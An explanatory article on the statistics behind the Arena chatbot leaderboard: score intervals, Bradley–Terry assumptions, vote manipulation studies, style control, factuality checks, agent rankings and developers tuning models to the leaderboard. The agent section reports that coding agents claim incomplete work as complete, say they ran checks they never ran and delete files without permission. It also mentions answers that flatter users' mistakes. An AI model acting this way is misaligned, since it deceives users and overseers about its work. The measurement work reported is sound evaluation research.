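| Raw rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ±10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ±5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ±6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
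| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ±4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ±5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1497 ±4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 1497 ±5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. Two other models have intervals that extend above 1516, so Gemini 4 Carbon's worst possible rank is third. Claude Opus 5.5's interval ends at 1513, and the intervals of the two leading Gemini models lie entirely above that, so Claude Opus 5.5's best possible rank is third.

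Arena adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule counts too many models as tied. Gemini 4 Carbon (1–3) and Claude Opus 4.7 (3–14) are tied under the rule because both spreads include third place. Yet Gemini 4 Carbon's score interval starts at 1516, and Claude Opus 4.7's ends at 1505. Each could be third under different assumptions about the other models, but Claude Opus 4.7 can't be ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon if both scores are within their intervals.

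Checking whether the score intervals overlap is better, though it can miss real differences. The intervals of Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder overlap slightly, between 1516 and 1517. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error for the gap between the scores is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For margins of 10 and 6, this is about 12 points. The gap is 15 points, so Gemini 4 Carbon is probably stronger. Its lead over Gemini 4 Argon is 4 points with a margin of 11, so either of those models could be the stronger one.

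The same calculation applies to the scores from September, when Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ±5, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ±4, according to IT之家. The gap of 2 ±6 is no evidence that either model was better. Even if the gap were exactly 2 points, Claude Fable 5 would beat Claude Opus 4.6 only 50.3% of the time.

The November leader had the fewest votes in the table, which is not a coincidence. With few votes, a new model's score can be too high or too low by luck, and the models with good luck end up at the top. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry could be accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and that otherwise a newer model might look stronger than it deserved. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results when comparisons were uneven. Arena's weights and minimum vote count address part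 of this problem, but readers still have to look at the margin of error.

The scores of three new models have so far stayed within their first margins of error, although three models are a small sample. Claude Fable 5.1 entered in September with 1504 ±11 from 2,906 votes and had 1503 ±5 from 22,408 votes in late November. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 1494 ±9 to 1497 ±4, and Muse Spark 1.2 went from 1499 ±10 to 1493 ±6.

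New entries can also change the ranks of other models. The week after the one shown in the table, Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place with a score of 1513 ±9. Its interval overlaps with those of the leader and the tenth-place model, so its rank spread covers roughly the whole top ten. A headline calling it the third-best model in the world reports only its raw rank.

### What the formula assumes

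Bradley–Terry gives each chatbot a single strength across all kinds of prompts. A model that is excellent at code and poor at poetry therefore gets a score in between, which describes neither ability. The usual remedy is to calculate a separate score for each kind of prompt, but each score is then based on fewer votes and has a wider margin of error. In September's coding ranking, Claude Opus 4.7 had a margin of ±6, compared with ±4 overall. Muse Spark 1.2 had only 935 coding votes and a margin of ±20.

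The formula also assumes a strict form of transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by a score gap equal to the sum of the other two gaps. The 69% in the first example came from adding gaps this way. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A small arena can check whether the assumption holds by comparing predicted and recorded win rates. For a choice between two finalists, the direct result is more informative than the scores if it rests on enough votes.

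Every chatbot must also be linked to every other through some chain of comparisons. Models from 2023 and 2026 can share a scale only because both have been compared with models from the years between. If no chain connects two groups of models, the votes contain no information about the gap between them. A chatbot that has won all its battles poses a similar problem, because its best-fitting strength is infinite. This won't happen to a model with thousands of votes, but it can easily happen in the first week of an office trial.

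Finally, the standard formula treats all pairs of chatbots as equally noisy. Two versions of the same chatbot may do well and badly on the same prompts, so even a small difference in quality shows up consistently. Chatbots from different developers may do well on different prompts, and this variation can obscure the same average difference. Ameli and colleagues therefore divide the gap between two chatbots' strength scores by a measure of how much the difference varies for that pair. For example, a gap that normally gives a 55% win rate gives 60% if the difference varies half as much as usual.

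They also use these correlations to group chatbots into performance tiers. Tiers probably suit the November table better than ten separate places.

### How much a handful of votes can matter

A margin of error describes how much random variation in the votes could change a score. Another way to test a ranking is to look for the few votes that affect it most. Huang and colleagues (2026) did this and found that removing a small number of comparisons could change which models rank at the top. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the approach to adding and reversing votes, and applies it to seven datasets, including two from sport.

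Because trying every combination of votes would take far too long, the researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the leader's advantage, changed the most influential ones, and recalculated the ranking to confirm the result. The table gives the smallest number of changes they found that put a different competitor in first place.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
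| Arena text votes | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena with AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 |
| Arena image-understanding votes | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| Arena web development votes | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 3 |

Removing five of the 57,477 votes can change the leader only when the top two models are almost level, and in that case the margins of error would already have shown that first place was undecided. For a model with 1,000 votes against equal opponents, removing one defeat raises the score by about a third of a point, so removing five raises it by less than two points. Reversing a vote has about twice the effect of removing it, which fits most of the table but not the web development votes.

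The size of the dataset matters less than the leader's advantage. MT-Bench has far fewer votes than the Arena text data, but it took 92 removals to change its leader. The basketball data has almost twice as many comparisons as the Arena text data, and its leader changed after 24 removals.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a harder test, in which the lower-placed model had to finish so far ahead that the two intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but in several datasets changing 5% of the votes or fewer was still enough. This result is more troubling because a limited number of well-chosen votes can produce a lead that looks statistically secure. Randomly chosen changes hardly affected the overall order, so careless voters are much less of a danger than someone who targets the votes that most affect the ranking.

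Removing a model and all its battles could also reorder many of the others, which matters when a platform retires old models. In a small arena, both tests take a few minutes. The first is to recalculate the scores without the five votes that help the winner most, and the second is to recalculate them without each losing model in turn. If the winner changes in either test, the arena should report a tie.

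## Checking what a preference vote measures

A narrow margin of error means Arena has measured voters' preferences precisely, but those preferences can still be a poor guide to quality. Most voters can see at a glance whether an answer is clear and polite. Checking whether it is correct may take several minutes and require knowledge of the subject that people asking a question often lack.

The effect of voters' mistakes on a ranking depends on whether the mistakes are random or favor one model. Suppose careful judges would prefer model A to model B by 60 to 40, but a random 15% of voters pick the wrong answer. A's share falls to 57% and its rating lead shrinks from 70 points to 49, but it stays ahead. Now suppose instead that a fifth of the voters who should choose A choose B because B sounds more confident. A's share falls to 48%, and B takes the lead.

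### How often experts agree with voters

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by having experts judge some of the battles again. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, saw the answers without the models' names and looked up facts with a search engine. They took three to five minutes on each battle.

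Voters agreed with experts in 73% to 83% of battles, and the two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They attribute the experts' disagreements mostly to prompts with no single right answer.

These agreement rates look high partly because GPT-4-Turbo won so often. If one judge picks it 81% of the time and another 89% of the time, they will agree in about 75% of battles even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. The last column of the table gives this baseline for each pair of judges. It assumes every verdict picks a winner, so accounting for ties would change it somewhat.

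| Weaker model | Judges compared | Agreement | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

In the battles with Llama-2-13B, voters agreed with the first expert no more often than the baseline. In the battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second expert agreed with voters more often than with the first expert. Each agreement rate has a margin of error of at least six percentage points, so the study can't show exactly how much worse voters are than experts.

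The win rates are more informative. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles, a lead of about 254 points. The two experts preferred it in 89% and 87%, leads of about 370 and 329 points. Voters also gave it a smaller lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo than either expert did. The voters' mistakes shrank the gaps between models without changing their order, as random mistakes would.

This is good evidence that voters can recognise a much stronger model, but it doesn't show that they can rank models as close together as today's leaders. All three models are also long out of date. Today's leaders presumably make subtler mistakes than Llama-2-13B did, while voters' standards have risen, so the 73% to 83% can't be taken as the accuracy of today's votes.

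An organisation with its own arena can repeat the check. It should use battles between the models it has shortlisted, because easier comparisons inflate the agreement rate, and have two specialists judge each battle independently. At four minutes a battle, judging 100 battles takes the specialists about 13 hours combined. They should also know what the original voter needed, since an answer that looks thin to a lawyer may have been all the sales team wanted.

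### Errors that voters miss

An older experiment gives a reason to expect voters to make mistakes that don't cancel out. In *Style Over Substance*, first posted in 2023, Wu and Aji gave raters answers with deliberate flaws. The raters rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Arena's study *Factuality in the Arena* (July 2026) measured factual errors in its own battles. It sampled about 130,000 text battles and split each answer into separate claims. AI search agents then estimated the chance that each claim was true, leaving out any that they couldn't settle by searching the web. A statement about the default setting of a programming function counts as a claim, but an opinion or a detail in an invented story does not.

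In 76% of the battles, at least one answer contained a checkable claim. The average answer had five such claims, and 87% of all claims were true. If errors fell at random, about half of the answers with five claims would contain a false one. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share is likely lower, but false claims are common enough to affect votes.

Models that voters liked more were only slightly more factual. Arena describes preference and factuality as "largely orthogonal", meaning that one gives little information about the other. A refusal contains no false claims but usually loses the vote. A long answer full of facts may win because it looks thorough, even if it contains more errors. Of the July 2026 models, voters generally preferred Anthropic's, but OpenAI's newest were generally more factual.

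Arena now offers a ranking that combines the two measures. For each battle with checkable claims, it compares the average chance of truth on each side and turns the difference into a win, with a larger difference counting as a stronger win. It then looks for the scores that minimise

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

where each *L* on the right measures how badly the scores predict that kind of result, and *w* is the weight on facts. (The full calculation also includes a small penalty that keeps the scores stable.) The weight is 25%. Visitors have to switch this ranking on themselves, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains, so the text scores that people usually quote don't include it.

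Under the rules, if only one answer makes checkable claims, the battle counts as a tie on facts when those claims are true overall and as a loss for that answer when they are false overall. A model can therefore avoid losing on facts by making no checkable claims, and only the votes penalise it for being unhelpful.

Averaging treats all claims as equally important. An answer with nine trivial truths and one dangerous mistake about a dose scores 90%, while an answer with four truths and one wrong date scores only 80%. Someone choosing a medical chatbot would therefore still need a doctor to read the answers.

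### How style control works

Voters may also reward how an answer looks. Style control estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the scores. LMSYS introduced it in *Does style matter?* (August 2024), partly to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low.

It covers four features: the length of the answer in tokens, and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as almost equally long, with a value of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then rescales the values so that the features are comparable. The results, *z*, go into the Bradley–Terry formula next to the models' strengths:

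$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The computer estimates the strengths (ξ) and the style coefficients (γ) together from the same votes. A positive coefficient means that voters tend to favour the answer with more of that feature. LMSYS ran the calculation with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

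| Feature | All four | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Multiplying a coefficient by 173.7 converts it to arena points. One unit of extra length adds about 43 points, which gives a model a 56% chance of beating an equally strong one. One unit of extra lists adds about 5 points.

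The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the calculation leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then includes some of the effect of length. Anything else that the formula omits can distort the coefficients in the same way.

A small example shows how style control separates length from strength. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and doubling an answer's length adds one unit of *z*. In 100 battles the answers are equally long, and A wins 50. In another 100, A's answer is twice as long, and A wins 56. A wins 53% overall, so the ordinary formula puts it 21 points ahead. Style control attributes A's extra wins to length, because A has no advantage when the answers are equally long. The gap falls to zero, and the length coefficient is about 0.24.

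If A's answers had been twice as long in every battle, it would be impossible to tell from these votes alone whether A won because its answers were longer or because they were better. The length coefficient would have to come from battles between other models.

### Which models moved

The table shows how six models' overall ranks changed when LMSYS introduced style control. Models could share a rank at the time, and five were tied for sixth before the adjustment.

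| Model | Before | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, lost the most. Claude 3 Opus rose six places, mainly because its formatting had been plain. Correcting for length alone moved it only from 16th to 14th. Llama 3.1 405B's overall place didn't change, although LMSYS's announcement also lists it among the models that rose substantially. It gained one place on hard prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to joint first.

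Style control was optional at first but had become the default by 26 August 2025, when Arena's changelog recorded an exception for the search ranking. Style affected votes on search answers differently, so Arena returned that ranking to the ordinary formula, without style control, while it studied the effect. Similarly, a style coefficient estimated from chat votes may not suit an organisation whose staff mainly ask for sourced research or code.

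### What the adjustment can remove by mistake

In the example with A and B, suppose A's longer answers won because they included a worked calculation that B left out. The votes would be the same, and style control would still remove A's advantage. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

The formula already gives each model its own strength, so its estimate of the effect of length comes largely from how each model's results vary with the length of its answers. It then applies that estimate to differences between models. But a model that writes more on a particular prompt may be adding substance, while another may be wordy all the time. Because the same coefficient corrects both, it can overcorrect one and undercorrect the other.

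LMSYS planned to settle the matter with randomised trials. Even a small arena can easily test formatting this way by removing the headers, bold type and bullet points from a random half of the answers before anyone sees them, without changing the words. Any difference in win rates between the halves then comes from formatting. Length is harder to test because shortening an answer nearly always removes some content.

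Style control also changes what a score predicts. Adjusted scores estimate which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. In the example, they predict that A wins half its battles, although it won 53%. A company whose customers will see the answers as the models write them should look at both rankings and, if the rankings differ, read a few dozen answers.

### What stays in the score

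The first version left out tone, among other features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used an AI model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%. Very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54%, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult.

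These win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone, since the more cheerful models may also have been better in other ways. When LMArena added tone and emojis to style control, length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The largest tone coefficient was −0.043, for negative answers, and emojis had almost no effect. Even so, the change lowered xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental Llama 4 model, and raised Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral tone. Meta had customised the Llama 4 model for human preference, according to a statement from the platform quoted by Willison (2025).

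An answer can flatter a voter without being cheerful. If it calmly agrees with a mistaken belief, it would be labelled neutral in tone. An organisation can test for this kind of flattery by collecting prompts that contain a factual error and counting how often an answer that agrees with the error beats one that corrects it. If the agreeing answer wins regularly, chatbots are scoring higher for going along with users' mistakes.

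Speed can influence votes too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival voting platform that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. No list of features will be complete, however, and each addition raises the same question of whether the adjustment removes a bias or a merit. Adjusting for loading time may remove a merit, since few users would consider a fast answer a fault.

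### When the work is too long to check

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Few voters could properly compare the results of two agent sessions. *Agent Arena* (2026) reports that in one week of Arena's Agent Mode, the average session used tools 16.5 times, and coding sessions produced roughly 1,000 lines of code each. Nearly a third of sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input, or about 95,000 English words.

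Arena's agent ranking, which opened on 4 June 2026, doesn't use pairwise votes. The site assigns a model to each session at random, records how the session goes, and compares each model's average result with the average across all models. If 70% of tasks succeed across all models and 76% succeed with one of them, that model's effect is plus six percentage points. Because assignment is random, no model gets easier tasks except by luck.

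At launch the ranking averaged five measures:

- Confirmed success: whether the user finally clicked approve or disapprove for the task.
- Praise versus complaint: whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints.
- Steerability: whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to fix a mistake.
- Bash recovery: how many further commands the agent needed after one of its commands failed. (Bash is a common command-line program.)
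- Tool hallucination: whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

The first three still depend on what the user notices. Someone who can't read code may approve a website with a security hole, just as a voter may choose a wrong answer that sounds confident. The other two come from the record of the session, so an agent can't improve them by pleasing the user. But they cover only the mechanics of the work, such as whether commands run without error, so an agent can do well on them and still build the wrong thing.

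Arena has already corrected two of these measures. The original steerability score covered only what happened after a correction, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Since 30 September it has covered every turn that Arena can judge. Bash recovery had the same flaw, and on 12 October Arena replaced it with bash reliability, which counts failures per command. Many models' scores shifted, so a difference between an agent score from August and one from November could reflect a new definition rather than progress.

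In November, Arena reorganised its agent ranking into several indexes. As of 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers 69 models and combines task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 107 points at its highest setting, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 is eight points ahead of it on task completion alone. The median coding task costs about $33 with Fable and $8 with Sonnet, so buyers who mainly care about finished work have good reason to look at the separate scores.

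Task completion is hard to judge when an agent misreports its own work. Arena found that agents sometimes present an incomplete job as complete, which it calls "bluffing". *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe cases of misrepresented success in only around 2% of them, but a user's approval is least informative in those cases.

The Alignment Index, which Arena launched on 8 October, measures this kind of failure. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions, counting actions the user hadn't authorised, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion. It names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. It also reports that leading models still delete files without permission and claim to have run checks they never ran. A user who sees only the final message couldn't detect those false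 claims, so for evaluating long agent work, this index is more useful than another million votes would be.

Preference votes are also limited when the request is harmful, since a person who asks for help with a scam will presumably prefer the agent that helps. On 3 December Arena published a separate safety ranking, covered in ifeng's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Working offline, Arena gave 735 dangerous requests from real conversations to 15 open-weight models, five times each. The models complied in about 15% of runs, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The average rose to 28.8% when Arena counted a request if any of the five attempts succeeded. The ranking is a preview and doesn't yet include GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

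## Limiting how far developers can tune to the leaderboard

A developer can raise its Arena score by building a better model, or by studying what Arena's visitors ask and vote for and tuning a model to suit them.

Memorising the answers, the crudest form of cheating, is very hard in an arena evaluation. Arena's visitors write new prompts every day, so developers cannot collect them in advance, and most prompts have no single right answer. Hiding the models' names also keeps a developer's reputation from influencing the vote.

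### How new the prompts are

In June 2026 one of Arena's co-founders said that about 80% of each day's queries were new. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) had found a similar share in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed criticism of Arena so far. Most of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks, which gave them access to the prompts Arena sends to Cohere's models and also an interest in the result.

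Among 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Counting prompts with nearly the same meaning raised this to 9%.

The 7.3% figure is more relevant to cheating, because a developer can only prepare for prompts it has already seen. Suppose a developer had stored excellent answers to 7.3% of next month's prompts and won 70% of those battles instead of 50%. Its overall win rate would rise to about 51.5%, which would add 10 points to its score. This is probably an overestimate, because Arena filters out duplicates before scoring. But Cohere saw only part of the traffic, so a developer with more of December's prompts would have recognised more of January's.

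### Learning what voters ask and like

New prompts give much less protection against a developer that learns what the prompts have in common. A model trained on thousands of Arena conversations can learn the distribution of requests (which kinds come up and how often) and the kind of answer that wins, without memorizing any particular answer. Similarly, a student who works through ten years of past exam papers learns which topics come up and what examiners reward, even without seeing this year's questions.

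Singh and colleagues tested how much this helps. They trained three copies of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters, which is small compared with leading models, changing only the training data. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three training mixes. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

Each copy then answered the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a fixed test that Arena's team built from visitors' harder prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

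| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Raising the win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% would be a gain of about 200 points on Arena's scale. Three-quarters of that gain came with the first 30% of Arena data. Singh and colleagues report the result as a 112% relative gain and note that they did not try to find the best training settings.

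In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena, then called LMArena, correctly objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues defend their choice by citing a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard results and Arena's own ranking. But that correlation doesn't come from models tuned this way, and it could weaken once developers start tuning for Arena-Hard. The same training is unlikely to add 200 points on the live ranking, but a smaller gain is still quite likely, since human voters send the same kinds of prompts.

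Singh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU scores that the gains are specific to Arena and don't carry over to general ability. The scores are limited evidence for this, because a model could become much better at writing letters or explaining code without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly. Arena conversations also contain answers from many strong models, so some of the improvement may have come from copying better answers. A better test would use open-ended prompts from outside Arena, such as a company's help desk. If the model trained on Arena data also won there, the training would have taught it something useful beyond Arena.

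Learning the distribution of Arena prompts differs from memorising answers. A model that has memorised MMLU is no better at new questions on the same subjects. The model in the experiment improved on prompts it was unlikely to have seen, so anyone whose requests resemble those on Arena would benefit. People with other needs, such as a law firm with long contracts, might notice no difference, or might even get a worse model because the Arena data replaced other training data.

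Developers can benefit from the conversations without training on them. They can use the conversations to decide how much code or maths to include in the training data, or as a pattern for artificial examples.

### Picking the luckiest of ten variants

Arena also lets developers test private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model that appear in battles under code names. A developer can test several, see all the scores, and release only the one that scored highest. This raises the developer's score even if the variants are identical.

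Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model, all with a true score of 1,500, and each collects 3,000 votes. Luck will push some scores above 1,500 and others below. Each copy has an even chance of scoring too high, so the chance that none of the ten does is one in 1,024. More generally, if *F(x)* is the chance that one score is below *x*, the chance that all *N* scores are below *x* is *F(x)* multiplied by itself *N* times:

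$$P(\text{best score} \le x) = F(x)^N$$

This chance shrinks as *N* grows, so the best score tends to rise. If the errors follow a normal distribution, its expected value is:

$$E[\text{best score}] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma$$

Here *μ* is the true score, *σ* is the typical error of one score, and *c* is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. The typical error is 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about half the published margin. With 3,000 votes it is 6.34 points. For ten draws *c* is 1.54, so the highest-scoring copy should score about 10 points above its true score.

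| Identical variants | *c* | Expected excess, 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 12,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 7 |

Going from ten variants to 50 adds only four points at 3,000 votes, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Halving the excess takes four times as many votes. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that, for rankings based on a set of tasks, halving the expected inflation of the winner's score similarly takes about four times as many tasks. It recommends that developers claim a record only if their lead is larger than this inflation.

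For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate an excess of 17.7 points, while LMArena puts the effect of 50 tests at about 11. The figure in the table is between the two. Singh and colleagues use a common approximation for *c*, the square root of 2 ln *N*, which is too high for an *N* this small. All three estimates put the gain from luck alone between 10 and 20 points, which is a lot in a top ten that spans 26 points.

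Singh and colleagues also tested this on the site in March 2025 by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the margin on the 17-point gap was about 30, and LMArena was right to say that the two scores agreed within their errors. But a developer that published only the 1069 would still have gained four places, and readers who ignore the margins would have believed the higher ranking.

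### Picking the variant that voters like best

Near the end of development, a company typically has several different candidates, one a little better at code and another at conversation. Singh and colleagues entered two such versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margin of error on that 38-point gap is about 34 points, so the difference was probably at least partly real.

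When the variants differ, their scores vary for two reasons, and the combined spread is:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

Suppose the true scores of ten variants typically differ from their average by 20 points, and each variant has 3,000 votes. The measured scores then typically differ from their average by 21 points, and the best should score about 32 points above the average. Luck accounts for only three of those points, because the error in each score is small compared with the real differences. The other 29 reflect voters' real preference for that variant.

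Choosing among variants can change the order of two developers. If company A's ten variants average 1,480, the one it picks should have a true score of about 1,509. Company B, which enters one model with a true score of 1,500, then ranks lower, although its model is 20 points better than company A's average variant. Singh and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation of two families of models.

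Singh and colleagues also simulated how the best score grows with the number of variants, but the preprint of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two conflicting results. A summary box puts the gain at about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text and an appendix put it at about 50 points from 20. More variants can't produce a smaller gain if everything else stays the same. The abstract and slides for the version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, don't resolve the conflict because neither gives a figure for the simulation.

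The 50-point gain from 20 variants is the better figure to quote because it implies a total spread of about 27 points, which is plausible for candidates from one project. A 100-point gain from ten variants would need a spread of 65. In its reply, LMArena disputes a claim of "100+ points" and refers to an "original plot", so the higher number is probably left over from an earlier draft. Both results depend on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose. LMArena called that choice arbitrary, and the simulation is indeed weak evidence of how much any particular developer gained.

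### Meta's 27 variants and the Llama 4 episode

To find out how many variants developers were testing, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, or about 150 on a typical day. They asked each anonymous model who had made it. Asking this automatically disqualified the battles, so the research didn't affect the ranking.

Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta in the main text arena, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Including the arena for questions about images, Meta had 43. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate, since models can misidentify their developer and 14 more did not name one. Meta was also about to release Llama 4, so the counts probably exaggerate its usual lead over other developers.

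In April 2025 a version of Llama 4 called Maverick entered the ranking in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It turned out to be a different model from the one Meta had released to developers. According to the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), Meta described it in its materials as an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality". Researchers who compared the two models noticed that the Arena version wrote longer answers with more emojis.

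Luck can't explain much of that second place. Picking the best of 27 identical variants adds about 13 points at 3,000 votes each, and the ranked version was visibly different from the released one. Meta had apparently found or made a model that suited Arena's voters. The votes for it may have been sincere, and they measured what they were supposed to measure, but a company choosing a model from the ranking couldn't get the version that had received the score.

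### Who gets the prompts and the battles

Private variants also give developers data. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer receives every prompt that Arena sends to it. Under the rules at the time, a developer whose model ran elsewhere could ask for only 20% of the data from its battles. Each extra variant brings in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

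Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Developers of closed models received 61.4% in total, compared with 29.7% for 83 models with downloadable weights and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models.

LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the battles in its official statistics, not the 8.9% reported by the study. The figures differ mostly because LMArena counts any model with downloadable weights as open, including Llama and Google's Gemma, while the study's figure covers only models with a permissive licence. The study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Closed models got most of the data by either count.

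Some models also appeared far more often than others. On 28 February 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was in 34 of the 100 battles the researchers sampled. On its highest day, the only model from Reka, a small company, was in 5 of 151. Using each developer's highest day exaggerates the rates, because the highest of several samples is partly luck, and a sample of 100 battles has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. But the gap between 34% and 3% is much too large to be due to chance.

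LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors then enjoy the site more. That is a sensible reason, and the weighting of votes keeps the extra appearances from affecting scores directly. But leading developers still receive more prompts, which they can use to stay in the lead.

### How well Arena's reply holds up

LMArena mainly argued that the effect of private testing is small and temporary. New visitors keep voting after a release, so a lucky score drifts back towards the true one. It added that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

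The argument about luck is sound. In the example with ten identical copies, the winner starts with an excess of 10 points from 3,000 votes. The excess falls to six points after 2,000 fresh votes and to one point after 27,000. If Arena dropped the old votes, the excess would disappear at once. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that developers can't benefit from lucky private scores as long as the public ranking uses only fresh votes.

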